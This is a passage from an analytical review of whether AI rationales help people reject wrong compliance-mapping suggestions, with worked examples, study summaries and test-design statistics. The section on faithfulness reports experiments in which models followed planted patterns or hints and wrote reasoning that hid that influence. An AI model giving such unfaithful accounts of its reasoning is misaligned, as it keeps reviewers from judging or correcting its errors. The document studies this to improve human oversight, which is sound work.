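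Training with the judge raised CALLM's average F1 score for classification from 0.559 to 0.639, compared with 0.617 for GPT-4o given a few examples. The judge also scored CALLM's rationales higher than GPT-4o's (0.74 vs. 0.53), but this is weak evidence that they are better, because CALLM was trained to score well with the same judge.

Xu and colleagues therefore also asked five volunteers, two of whom knew something about modern slavery compliance, to compare 54 pairs of responses each. Without knowing which model had written them, the volunteers chose the response in each pair that better satisfied the compliance rules. CALLM won 200 of the 270 votes (74.1%). The volunteers preferred it on seven of the nine criteria and preferred GPT-4o on the other two, signatures and remediation. Xu and colleagues suggest that people sometimes favour fluency over fidelity to the rules.

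The volunteers only stated preferences and didn't have to accept or reject anything, so the study can't show whether CALLM's rationales would help a reviewer catch its mistakes. Their preferences also didn't match accuracy well. They favoured the model with the higher F1 score on only four of the nine criteria, whether we use GPT-4o's scores with or without examples. On approval, for instance, they preferred CALLM although GPT-4o was more accurate. This is only a rough comparison because each criterion had six pairs, but it gives no reason to treat preference as a substitute for counting errors.

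### Measuring whether a rationale exposes errors

In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose a more direct measure, "error verifiability", which is whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones after reading the rationale.

A rater first judges an answer without its rationale. The same rater, or a comparable one, then judges it with the rationale. The measure sorts the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether the verdict without the rationale was correct. In each group, it takes the share of correct verdicts with the rationale, and then averages the four shares:

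$$v_{\text{bal}} = \frac{v_{\text{FP}} + v_{\text{TN}} + v_{\text{FN}} + v_{\text{TP}}}{4}$$

The table shows the shares for one small model, Tulu 3.1, on a general knowledge test:

| Group | Answer | Verdict without rationale | Correct verdicts with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP | Wrong | Accepted, a mistake | 32.0% |
| TN | Wrong | Rejected, correctly | 83.5% |
| FN | Right | Rejected, a mistake | 49.4% |
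| TP | Right | Accepted, correctly | 94.1% |

The average is about 0.65. Each group counts equally, however many answers it contains, so a model's many right answers don't outweigh its rare errors. A reviewer who accepts every answer, like Reviewer A, gets 100% in the two groups of right answers and 0% in the other two, which averages to 0.5.

A score above 0.5 doesn't prove that the rationale helped, though. A rater who ignored the rationale and judged each answer afresh would score 0.8 if they were right 80% of the time in every group. The measure is more useful for comparing different rationales for the same answers. A company should also look at the two groups of wrong answers separately.

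Zhu and colleagues used five sets of mathematics and knowledge questions. Their raters were three small language models, because human ratings at that scale would have been impractical. To check the method, the researchers had 19 university students judge answers to competition mathematics problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time without a rationale and 80.9% with one. The difference is about four judgments out of 152, which is too small to show that rationales hurt. The language models agreed moderately with the students (kappa of about 0.5).

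The researchers also conclude that training a model to follow instructions makes it much more accurate but not consistently more verifiable. The results in their appendix are more favourable. In all eight combinations of model and test, the verifiability score was 5 to 13 points higher at the end of training than at the start. But almost all of the gain came from raters getting better at confirming right answers. On wrong answers, the average share of correct verdicts changed by between −9 and +3 points, so raters did not reliably get better at spotting errors.

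Wrong answers from larger models were often harder to catch. On the knowledge test, averaging the two groups of wrong answers, raters judged about 16% of DeepSeek-V3's correctly, against 66% for a much smaller model called OLMo 2. Better mapping tools may therefore not make review easier. Part of the gap may arise because the questions that a strong model gets wrong tend to be hard, and the raters were small models that may not have known the answers. Llama 4 Maverick was one exception, with 90% accuracy on the competition mathematics and the highest verifiability score there.

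Zhu and colleagues tried several ways of making rationales more useful without changing the answers. Rewriting them as numbered steps, in more formal language or in fewer words had small and inconsistent effects, and all three made the rationales less useful on school arithmetic. Hedging only the rationales in which the model was least confident didn't help much either, because the models' confidence was often a poor guide to whether they were right. Hedging every rationale worked about as well.

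Two methods did help, and both added new information. For mathematics, a model compared the answer with other attempts at the same question and rewrote the rationale to point out where they disagreed, which raised scores by 2 to 8 points. For knowledge questions, a stronger model checked each claim in the rationale and inserted a note beside any that was wrong or unverifiable, which raised scores by 3 to 9 points. Comparing attempts gave no consistent gain on knowledge questions.

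Legal rationales are probably more like the knowledge questions, since they are mostly claims about what a text requires. A note that "the provision covers any individual, not only employees" would have exposed the broker's error. But the checking model's note has to be correct, and Verma's results suggest that models often mistake a related passage for a supporting one. Zhu and colleagues did not test legal reasoning, and they used language models rather than people to judge the rewritten rationales.

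### Do models report their real reasons?

Faithfulness needs a different kind of test, because readers can't tell from a rationale what produced the answer. Researchers usually change something in the input and check whether the answer and the rationale change accordingly.

In *Explainable Compliance Detection with Multi-Hop Natural Language Inference on Assurance Case Structure*, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2025) run two tests on explanations from classifiers that compare data-processing contracts with GDPR requirements. Each explanation lists the words that supposedly mattered most. One test deletes those words and measures how far the classifier's confidence falls. The other keeps only those words and checks whether the classifier stays confident.

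Suppose a classifier is 90% confident that a clause meets a requirement, and its explanation is a list of words from the clause. If its confidence drops to 30% when those words are removed and stays at 85% when only those words are kept, the list is probably faithful. This test doesn't work directly for a written rationale, which may paraphrase the text or rely on outside knowledge.

Researchers test written reasons by planting an influence and checking whether the model mentions it. In a 2023 experiment, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). The models often chose (A) on new questions even when it was wrong, and wrote step-by-step arguments for it that rarely mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions for reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, the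 reasoning trace usually didn't mention the hint. The typed note in the broker's file could work like one of these hints.

Newer work is somewhat more positive. In a 2026 paper, Harry Mayne and colleagues argue that models' explanations of their own answers help predict how those models will behave. But as Zhu and colleagues summarise it, this self-knowledge doesn't produce justifications that people can verify. The results are compatible, since an explanation can be informative on average and still leave out the influence that caused a particular mistake. The experiments with planted patterns and hints used multiple-choice questions, so they don't measure how often legal rationales are unfaithful.

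To review a single mapping, a reviewer with the source text open needs a reason that is easy to check more than one that faithfully describes how the model decided. The reviewer would learn nothing about what the law requires from a faithful report that the model had followed word associations. Xu and colleagues similarly intend CALLM's rationales as material for a person to verify, not as an account of how the model decided.

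Even sound rationales can mislead reviewers about where else the model will go wrong if they don't reflect how the model reached its suggestions. Suppose the broker's reviewer reads 20 rationales, finds that they all discuss the wording of the regulation carefully, and decides to check only the suggestions that involve difficult definitions. If the model was in fact following the typed notes, its errors will be wherever the notes were wrong, including on easy provisions that the reviewer now skips.

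## Which rationale formats and review procedures help people reject wrong suggestions?

Some designs try to reduce over-reliance by making a model's output easier to check, and others by making people think before they accept it. Another mistake at the mortgage broker helps to compare them. Suppose the broker holds information on 3,000 consumers and has no written incident response plan. The model links this gap to section 314.4(h) of the Safeguards Rule, marks the requirement as "not met", and adds a rationale:

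> Section 314.4(h) requires a written incident response plan. The policy manual contains no such plan. The requirement is therefore not met.

The first two sentences are true, but the suggestion is wrong because section 314.6 exempts companies that hold information on fewer than 5,000 consumers. If the reviewer accepts the suggestion, the broker will write a plan it doesn't need and may report a breach that never happened. Under other laws, overlooking an exception could instead lead the reviewer to miss a duty.

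### Quotations linked to the source text

If each claim in a rationale links to the words that support it, the reviewer doesn't have to search for them. Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) tested such links on medical notes in *Traceable Text*. Readers saw a doctor's note beside GPT-4's summary of it, and pointing at a phrase in the summary highlighted the matching passage in the note. In one example, the summary mentioned tests to monitor the patient's blood pressure, but the linked passage asked for new cholesterol values and described the blood pressure as stable.

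Twenty people completed the study, most of them from a patient advisory council. Each answered four questions about summaries that contained real GPT-4 errors, two with links and two without. They got 70% right with links and 12.5% without, and links reduced the time per question from 2.9 minutes to 1.8. They were about equally confident with and without links. When the summaries were accurate, links raised the share of correct answers less, from 75% to 90%, and the difference was not significant.

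This is a very large effect, and readers could see the source text in both conditions. But a typical note was only about 300 words, and the researchers wrote questions whose answers depended on the errors. Readers also answered questions about a summary rather than accepting or rejecting a suggestion.

The links can be wrong. Medical experts checked 159 of them and found 129 completely correct. Some of the others led to only one of two relevant sentences. Experts needed 10 to 25 minutes to validate each note and its summary. At that rate, reviewing 100 mappings of similar length would take about 17 to 42 hours.

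A program can check an exact quotation by searching the source for the same words, and quotations also take readers less time to check. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, compared seven systems, ranging from lists of extracts to freely written answers. As the answers moved away from quotation, people found them up to 200% more useful but took up to three times as long to check the cited information. Someone reading a quotation still has to make sure that it isn't out of context, but doesn't have to check any rewording.

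A link can show reviewers where a statement in a rationale came from, but not what context the model left out. In the broker's case, the link would lead to section 314.4(h), which does require a plan. The exemption is in another section, and the rationale contains no statement about it to link.

Kambhamettu and colleagues' software partly remedies this by letting readers hold down a key to highlight every passage in the note that the summary used, which leaves the omitted text unhighlighted. This wouldn't work for a whole regulation, because almost all of the text would be unused. A mapping tool could apply it only to the sections on definitions, scope and exemptions, where section 314.6 would stand out as unused.

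Links can also lead people to trust wrong information. *HoT* (2025) tested highlights that connect facts in a question to the steps of a model's answer. The highlights helped people check answers faster but tended to make them believe that wrong answers were right. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) examined research reports by 14 language models and warns that working links to relevant pages can make people trust factually unreliable claims.

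### One question per legal element

A tool can also ask about exemptions directly. Rulemapping, a method that German courts and law firms have used for years, splits a law into yes-or-no questions and combines the answers with a fixed formula. In *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (2026), von Cossel uses language models to answer the questions, with a short guide to each legal element that an expert has prepared. The test case is section 130(1) of the German Criminal Code, on incitement to hatred. Simplified, the formula is:

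$$\text{punishable} = \text{attack} \land \text{likely to disturb the public peace} \land \text{protected target}$$

The symbol ∧ means "and", so a post is punishable only if all three answers are yes. One post in the data calls for ethnic Germans to be wiped out. It is an attack, and ethnic Germans count as a protected target. But according to a legal commentary that von Cossel cites, a majority group doesn't face the realistic threat of exclusion that the public peace element requires. The answer for that element is therefore no, and the post isn't punishable under this provision.

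The broker's case works in the same way:

$$\text{breach} = \text{covered company} \land \text{no exemption} \land \text{no written plan}$$

The broker is a covered company and has no plan, but it is exempt, so there is no breach. A reviewer who sees the three answers separately can check the exemption without rereading the whole argument. The number of consumers is in the company's records, so a program could answer that question without a language model.

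Von Cossel compared the method with a single long prompt that contained the same definitions and explained how the elements fit together. The table shows precision and recall for 868 social media posts. Low precision means many false alarms, and low recall means many missed posts.

| Model | Precision, separate questions | Recall, separate questions | Precision, single prompt | Recall, single prompt |
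|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 86% | 89% | 49% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 84% | 34% | 99% |
| o1 | 80% | 82% | 36% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 48% | 91% | 37% | 93% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75% | 50% | 37% | 94% |
| GPT-5 mini | 73% | 14% | 29% | 100% |

Asking separate questions reduced false alarms for every model. But the paper's main figures, 80% to 86% precision and 82% to 89% recall, cover only the first three models. They exclude GPT-5 mini, which missed 86% of the punishable posts.

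The formula makes such failures likely because one wrong "no" on a required element is enough to classify a punishable post as not punishable. If a model recognises each of three elements 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it finds only 86% of punishable posts. If it recognises each element 52% of the time, it finds only 14%. A wrong "yes" usually does less damage, because a post is classified as punishable only if the other answers are also "yes".

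The effect of a wrong "no" depends on how a company words its questions. It can hide a real breach if the formula defines a breach, as above, but if the formula defines compliance, it produces a false alarm, which is usually less harmful.

No reviewers took part, so we don't know whether seeing the answers one by one helps people spot a wrong one. The reference labels came from lay annotators, and the main test left out the 132 posts they disagreed about, which were probably among the hardest. Von Cossel is affiliated with the company behind Rulemapping.

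A legal researcher spent about three hours building the formula and guides for this one provision, and another four or five refining them on about 50 trial cases. If an expert forgets an exemption at this stage, the same error will occur in every later case that depends on that exemption.

The system in *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* also divides the decision into fixed steps. It finds about 40 possible headings for a product and cuts them to about ten, using only the text of each heading. It then loads the official notes that govern those headings, and one note that excludes the product can rule out an otherwise good match. The user sees three codes, each with a confidence score, points for and against, and word-for-word quotations from the notes.

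In a test with 632 products, the system's first choice matched the reference six-digit code for 64.2% of them, and one of its three choices matched for 78.3%. Showing all three codes therefore gives reviewers a chance to correct some of the system's wrong first choices, but for 21.7% of the products, none of the three codes matched the reference.

The system can also overlook a rule. The paper's introduction explains that a model without the right rule will classify 1.75 mm polylactic acid filament for 3D printers under the code for polylactic acid as a raw material, although plastic strands more than 1 mm thick have their own heading whatever they are made of. The system made this mistake in the test, and the paper attributes it to the ranking step not bringing out the rule clearly enough. Accurate quotations about polylactic acid would not have alerted a reviewer to the mistake.

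Customs officers didn't test the output. The closest thing to a review was an audit of the 226 products for which the system's first choice differed from the reference code. Another language model judged each case first, and an expert then confirmed or overrode its verdict. The expert concluded that the rules better supported the system in 96 cases and the reference in 34. The other cases were borderline or had faulty data. The paper reports a corrected accuracy of about 85.8%, but its own counts give 81.5%. It doesn't report how often the expert overrode the model, so the expert may have relied too much on the model's verdicts.

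### Reasons for and against

A two-sided rationale gives the reviewer an objection to consider. In the experiments by Palod and colleagues and by Si and colleagues, people accepted fewer wrong answers with two-sided rationales than with one-sided ones, but they also accepted fewer right answers.

This trade-off is hard to avoid, because a model that must always argue against the suggestion will do so even when the suggestion is right. If the tool gives both sides equal space, a weak objection can look as serious as a decisive one. For the broker, the model might object that a plan could exist outside the policy manual. That isn't why the suggestion is wrong, and a reviewer who looked for such a plan and found none might accept the suggestion with more confidence.

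Weak objections do more damage when the tool is usually right, because most of them then concern correct suggestions. A narrower instruction might work better, such as one telling the model to quote any definition, exemption or exclusion that would change the result, or to report that it found none. In the broker's case, this could well turn up section 314.6 if the model has the whole regulation. But a model that missed the exemption once may miss it again, and its report that it found none might then stop the reviewer from looking.

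### Judging before seeing the suggestion

A company can also change when reviewers see a suggestion. Researchers call interventions that interrupt quick, habitual decisions "cognitive forcing functions". Doctors use some, such as checklists and pauses before a diagnosis.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran an influential early test with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing them.

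When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% in the other three groups combined. Those three groups did not differ significantly. The interventions undid less than half of the harm, though. On the same questions, people without AI picked the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 27% with an intervention and 8% with immediate suggestions.

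Overall accuracy was almost the same with an intervention (57%) as without one (56%). Since people did better with an intervention when the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse when it was right. The averages imply that they picked the right ingredient about 67% of the time in those cases, down from 72% without an intervention. They also found the system more complex with an intervention.

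Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested newer interventions on advice from GPT-4o. 400 crowdworkers answered two LSAT questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars. Everyone, including the comparison group, answered alone before seeing the advice and could then change their answer. The comparison group saw an answer with an explanation. A second group also saw a reminder to verify it, and a third saw highlights on the words where the model's uncertainty was highest. The last group saw an explanation that left out the answer, so they had to infer the recommendation.

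The table shows how often people switched to the advice on the LSAT questions when their first answer had been different:

| What people saw | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and explanation | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| The same, with a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 27 |
| The same, with uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 |
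| Explanation without the answer | 58% | 37% | 21 |

All three interventions reduced over-reliance. Bo and colleagues measured appropriate reliance by dividing the rate of switching to right advice by the rate of switching to wrong advice. Only the reminder significantly improved this ratio, and only on the LSAT questions (p = 0.04). The paper reports 12 such comparisons across the two tasks, so one result at that level could easily be due to chance. Bo and colleagues conclude that the interventions generally failed to improve appropriate reliance. But the differences on the LSAT task were all in the right direction, so a modest benefit remains possible.

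The reminder adds almost no burden, but Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore it. Leaving out the answer made people spend much longer on the advice, and in the jar task it nearly doubled their time compared with the first attempt.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which AI recommendations biased psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. Three forcing interventions did not reduce that bias, particularly among participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

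Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested questions instead of delays. They asked 214 people recruited online to review GPT-4o's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. One group had to say what the AI had assumed in one step of its plan, a second had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed, a third answered both questions, and a fourth answered neither.

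The assumptions group missed the fewest errors and the what-if group missed the most, but neither differed significantly from the group with no questions. An analysis that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks put the groups in the opposite order, with the assumptions group least accurate. It also reversed the finding that people did worse on plans with errors. This may be because the adjusted analysis predicted wrong answers instead of right ones, in which case it would support the assumptions question. As published, the study is hard to use as evidence either way.

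The assumptions question does suit the broker's case, because the model's suggestion depends on the assumption that the duty applies to this company. A 30-second wait would help only a reviewer who used it to think about exemptions. Judging first likewise won't help a reviewer who forgets section 314.6. That reviewer will also conclude that the broker needs a plan, and the model's agreement will then seem to confirm it.

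Judging first also takes a lot of time. In the earlier invented example, mapping a control unaided took 20 minutes and checking a suggestion took 6, so judging every control first would eliminate the time saved. Before seeing any suggestions, the reviewer could instead make a single list of the exemptions that might apply to the company, which would take less time.

### Stated uncertainty and withheld rationales

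A tool could warn reviewers when a suggestion is doubtful. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, the group that saw a confidence percentage whenever the AI was unsure did not do significantly better than the group that saw only explanations.

Bo and colleagues' experiment highlighted words based on the probability the model gave them. Words with a log probability below −1 (a probability of about 37%) appeared in strong red, and other words below −0.5 (about 61%) appeared in pink. The table of LSAT results shows that people became warier of right advice as well as wrong advice. They also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than the comparison group did.

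Such highlights measure how sure the model was of its wording, not whether a claim is true. They would not help a reviewer catch the missed exemption. The model could be very sure, and correct, that section 314.4(h) requires a plan, and highlights cannot mark the missing sentence about section 314.6.

When the evidence for a suggestion is weak, the tool could instead withhold the rationale and show only the relevant passages. None of these experiments tested this, but the error rates from the experiment by Irons and colleagues allow an estimate (about 60% false acceptances and 2% false rejections with explanations, 19% and 16% with passages). Suppose a tool makes 1,000 suggestions, 100 of them wrong, and withholds 300 rationales, including those for 60 of the wrong suggestions:

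| What reviewers see | Wrong suggestions accepted | Right suggestions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A rationale every time | 60 | 18 |
| A rationale unless the evidence is weak | 35 | 52 |
| Passages every time | 19 | 144 |

Selective withholding falls between the other two policies on both kinds of error. In practice it might do worse, because reviewers could take the presence of a rationale as a sign that the suggestion is safe.

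The tool also needs a reliable way to detect weak evidence. It can't rely on the presence of a citation. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) found that whether one small model added a citation depended largely on whether names in the question matched names in the document. Searching the source for the quoted words is a better test, but the broker's rationale would pass it because section 314.4(h) does require a plan. The tool would withhold this rationale only if it also required evidence, such as the number of consumers, that somebody had checked the exemptions.

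### Comparing the options

| Option | Best evidence | Who took part | Main cost | Would it expose the missed exemption? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked quotations | Correct answers about faulty summaries rose from 12.5% to 70% (Kambhamettu and colleagues) | 20 lay readers, mostly from a patient council | Checking the links, at 10 to 25 minutes per short note | No, unless the tool also shows unused exemptions |
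| One question per legal element | Higher precision for all six models, but very low recall for one (von Cossel) | No reviewers | Seven to eight hours of expert work for one provision | Yes, if the expert included it and the answer is right |
| Stepwise classification with quoted notes | First choice matched the reference code for 64.2% of products (*A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification*) | No reviewers in a controlled test | Organising the rules in advance and updating them | Only if the system finds and applies the rule |
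| Reasons for and against | Fewer wrong answers accepted than with one-sided rationales (Palod and colleagues; Si and colleagues) | Lay people recruited online | More right suggestions rejected | Only if the model finds the exemption |
| Judging first, waiting or asking to see the suggestion | People followed 48% of wrong suggestions instead of 64% (Buçinca and colleagues) | 199 people recruited online | Extra time, and slightly worse results when the AI is right | Only if the reviewer thinks of it |
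| Question about the model's assumptions | Fewest missed errors, but no significant gain over no question (Ghosh and colleagues) | 214 people recruited online | An extra question for each review | Possibly, if the reviewer asks whether the duty applies |
| Reminder to verify | Switching to wrong advice fell from 56% to 44% (Bo and colleagues) | 400 crowdworkers across four groups | Almost none, but people may learn to ignore it | Only if the reviewer looks beyond the cited section |
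| Highlighted uncertainty | Switching to wrong advice fell from 56% to 38%, and to right advice from 66% to 52% (Bo and colleagues) | The same 400 crowdworkers | More time, and less use of right advice | No |
| Withholding weakly supported rationales | No direct test | Nobody | More reading, and probably more right suggestions rejected | Only if the tool requires evidence about exemptions |

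## How can an organisation test whether rationales help its own reviewers?

Rules on human review usually require people to check AI output but give no way of measuring how well they do it. The main national guidance for American lawyers is the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, an ethics opinion from July 2024. It advises lawyers to understand what a tool can and cannot do, and to verify its output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task.

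The opinion allows less checking when a lawyer's experience with a tool gives a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". Mississippi's bar has adopted the same wording, which a commentator in the National Law Review calls wrong. At the least, the wording is unclear about what kind of experience counts. A lawyer who has accepted 200 suggestions without reading the law has experience with the tool but doesn't know how many suggestions were wrong.

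Williams works out what evidence each of these duties requires. A lawyer understands a tool's limits when their confidence in it matches what it can do. Checking in proportion to the task requires error rates for each task, because the broker's tool might be good at finding the right provision but bad at judging whether a control fully satisfies it. Reviewing the output properly involves two more rates: how often the reviewer accepts correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. Williams considers the second the most critical.

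An organisation can't get these figures from a written policy. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 case that Williams discusses, a law firm's policy required lawyers to verify AI output independently, but a lawyer still filed documents containing invented material.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Under *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems must enable the people overseeing them to stay alert to the risk of trusting the output too readily, which the Act calls automation bias. Those people must also be able to interpret and override the output. Under *Article 26*, organisations that use the systems must separately assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

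Reviewers can know about automation bias and still accept wrong suggestions, especially if they have a quota to meet. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause this bias.

Article 14 probably doesn't cover most compliance mapping tools. It applies only to high-risk systems, which include AI in certain regulated products and AI for specified uses in eight areas. The law firm William Fry lists them as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A tool that maps a company's own security controls to a regulation doesn't obviously fall into any of these areas.

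If a European court used something like the Los Angeles assistant for default judgments, the tool would probably be high-risk, because it recommends whether a case meets legal requirements. According to the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a system that analyses the facts of a case and suggests to a judge how the law applies is high-risk, while one that only sorts incoming claims by type can be exempt. Leaving the final decision to a person wouldn't change the classification, because human involvement has no effect on it under the Commission's draft guidelines, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

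These duties don't apply yet. The 2026 amendments, published on EUR-Lex, moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the eight areas, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the same start dates.

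(Some recent work still uses the old date, including Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*. Their review of 122 studies also found that researchers often call for human oversight without specifying who reviews the output, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule it.)

### Why override rates mislead

Many companies will already have an override rate, the share of suggestions that reviewers reject or change. A low rate can mean the suggestions are good or nobody is checking them. Williams makes the same point about the share of outputs that reviewers accept unaltered, which legal aid organisations should track under New York guidance.

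Suppose two companies each process 1,000 suggestions and override 20, so both have an override rate of 2%. At the first company, the tool made 20 mistakes and the reviewers caught them all. At the second, it made 100 mistakes and the reviewers caught 20, so 80 wrong mappings are now in the record.

The rate becomes more useful if the company also knows how often the tool is wrong, for instance because experts have checked a random sample. Even if every override was justified,

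$$\text{false acceptance rate} \geq 1 - \frac{\text{override rate}}{\text{share of suggestions that are wrong}}$$

At the second company, this gives 1 − 2/10, so reviewers accept at least 80% of wrong suggestions. A gap this large is enough to show a problem without an experiment. But a higher override rate doesn't by itself show that reviewers are catching errors. If 10% of suggestions are wrong and reviewers override 10%, they may have caught every error, or they may have overridden only correct suggestions and accepted all the wrong ones.

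Override rates are no better for judging rationales, because if the rate falls after a company turns rationales on, reviewers may be rejecting fewer correct suggestions, accepting more wrong ones, or both.

### Setting up the test

A company can test whether rationales help its reviewers by randomly showing or hiding them and comparing the reviewers' decisions with answers that experts have settled. Williams doubts that this kind of measurement works for AI-drafted legal documents, because each one is unique and checking it can take as much work as writing it, but accepts it for software that sorts documents in lawsuits, because the set of documents is fixed and experts can label a sample at reasonable cost. Reviewing proposed mappings is much closer to sorting documents than to drafting them.

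The test could go as follows:

1. Choose one type of decision and define a right answer. "This control is relevant to the provision" and "this control fully satisfies the provision" need separate tests. Decide in advance how to count edits.
2. Have the tool produce a suggestion and a rationale for every item, and save both. If it wrote rationales for only half of the items, writing them might change the suggestions, and the two arms of the test would differ in more than what reviewers see.
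3. Have two experts settle the answers independently. They should write down their own mapping before seeing the tool's, and never see its rationale. A third expert can resolve disagreements, and the company should report any items that remain disputed separately, since even specialists often disagree about compliance.
4. Randomly assign half of the wrong suggestions and half of the right ones to appear with their rationales, and hide the rationales for the rest. Each reviewer should get a mixture of all four kinds in random order, so that practice and fatigue affect both arms equally.
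5. Keep the full source text one click away in both arms. Otherwise the test will partly measure the effect of having the law to hand.
6. Record each decision, the time it took, and whether the reviewer opened the source text. Include the time spent on wrong decisions, and compare all the items with a visible rationale with all the items without one, even if some reviewers ignored the rationales.

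The main results are the false acceptance and false rejection rates in each arm, and the log of opened sources helps to explain them. If rationales raise false acceptances and reviewers open the regulation less often, they are probably relying on the rationale instead of the regulation. If they open the regulation just as often, the rationale may be influencing how they read it.

Mixing items with and without rationales may lead the test to understate the benefit of rationales. After reading a rationale that mentions the small-company exemption in section 314.6, a reviewer may remember to look for exemptions in later items, including those without rationales. The company could instead show rationales only in randomly chosen weeks, but it would need many weeks to average out other differences between weeks.

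Some of the suggestions are known to be wrong, so the company should run the test on a copy of its records or correct the mappings immediately afterwards. It should also tell reviewers that test items will appear, without saying which ones they are. Knowing this may make reviewers more careful than usual, which is a reason to spread the items over several months of ordinary work.

### Real errors and planted ones

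The best wrong suggestions to use in the test are the tool's own mistakes, but finding them takes a lot of expert time. If one suggestion in ten is wrong, experts have to examine about 800 to find 80 errors. The company could then save reviewers' time by leaving many of the correct suggestions out of the test, but reviewers who see errors more often than usual may check more carefully than they would in normal work.

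Planting errors takes less work than finding real ones, because whoever changes a provision number, or changes "partly" to "fully", already knows the result is wrong. But planted errors may be easier to spot. A randomly substituted provision is often about a different subject, while a model's own mistakes tend to be plausible. The results can also depend heavily on the type of error planted. Verma's test of citations used models rather than people, and the models caught substituted cases far more often than wrong pages.

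The rationale can also reveal a planted error. If the original rationale is kept, it will support a different provision from the one shown. If the company asks the model to justify the wrong provision, the new rationale may be less convincing than one the model writes when it is mistaken, or may even contradict the answer, as some did in the experiment by Irons and colleagues.

A good compromise is to copy the pattern of a real mistake. The broker's tool missed the words "any individual", so a tester could pair other broad provisions with narrower controls and keep the cases where the tool makes the same mistake unprompted. Any remaining planted errors need their own row in the results. If reviewers catch 90% of planted errors and 50% of real ones, the combined figure depends mostly on how many of each the tester included.

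### How many suggestions the test needs

The false acceptance rate depends only on wrong suggestions, so those determine the size of the test. A standard approximation for the number needed in each arm is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times [p_1(1 - p_1) + p_2(1 - p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the false acceptance rates in the two arms. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if rationales have no effect, the test will wrongly show an effect about one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so if the true rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the test will detect the difference about four times in five.

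A fall from 60% to 30% gives 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.21) / 0.09, or about 40. A fall from 30% to 20% gives 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 290.

| Change in false acceptance rate | Wrong suggestions per arm | All suggestions per arm, if one in ten is wrong | Both arms together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 30% | about 40 | 400 | 800 |
| 30% to 20% | about 290 | 2,900 | 5,800 |
| 60% to 50% | about 385 | 3,850 | 7,700 |
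| 30% to 25% | about 1,250 | 12,500 | 25,000 |

A rise between the same two rates needs the same numbers. Halving the size of the change roughly quadruples the test.

The first row is close to the gap that Irons and colleagues found between people who had only explanations and people who had the full article. But in this test, everyone gets the source text. In the three earlier studies that compared evidence alone with evidence plus a rationale, the change in false acceptance ranged from −3 to +11 points. A company should therefore plan for an effect closer to the second row, or accept that its test can detect only a very large one.

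If two experts each spend ten minutes on every suggestion, the 800-suggestion test takes about 270 hours of expert time in total, and the 5,800-suggestion test takes more than 1,900.

A small test that finds no significant difference doesn't show that rationales are safe. Suppose reviewers see 40 wrong suggestions with rationales and 40 without, and accept 12 in each group. The measured effect is zero, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 20 percentage points in the acceptance rate to a rise of about 20. The organisation should report that range alongside the result.

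False rejections are usually easier to measure because right suggestions outnumber wrong ones. Detecting a rise in the false rejection rate from 5% to 11% takes about 320 right suggestions per arm, and the smallest test in the table has 360.

### Why repeated judgments raise the numbers

The formula assumes that judgments are independent. In practice, a few reviewers each make many judgments, and a lenient reviewer tends to be lenient throughout. Ten judgments from one person therefore contain less information than one judgment from each of ten people.

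The problem is worst when each reviewer works in only one arm. The number of judgments needed then rises by a factor known as the design effect:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

Here *m* is the number of wrong suggestions each reviewer judges, and *ρ* measures how alike one reviewer's judgments are, from 0 (no more alike than different people's) to 1 (identical). If *m* is 10 and *ρ* is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The 40 judgments per arm then rise to 76, which takes about eight reviewers, and the 290 rise to about 550, which takes 55 reviewers.

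More suggestions can't make up for having too few reviewers. With four reviewers per arm and the same *ρ*, each arm's judgments are worth at most 4 / 0.1 = 40 independent ones, however many suggestions each person reviews. That is too few to reliably detect a fall from 30% to 20%.

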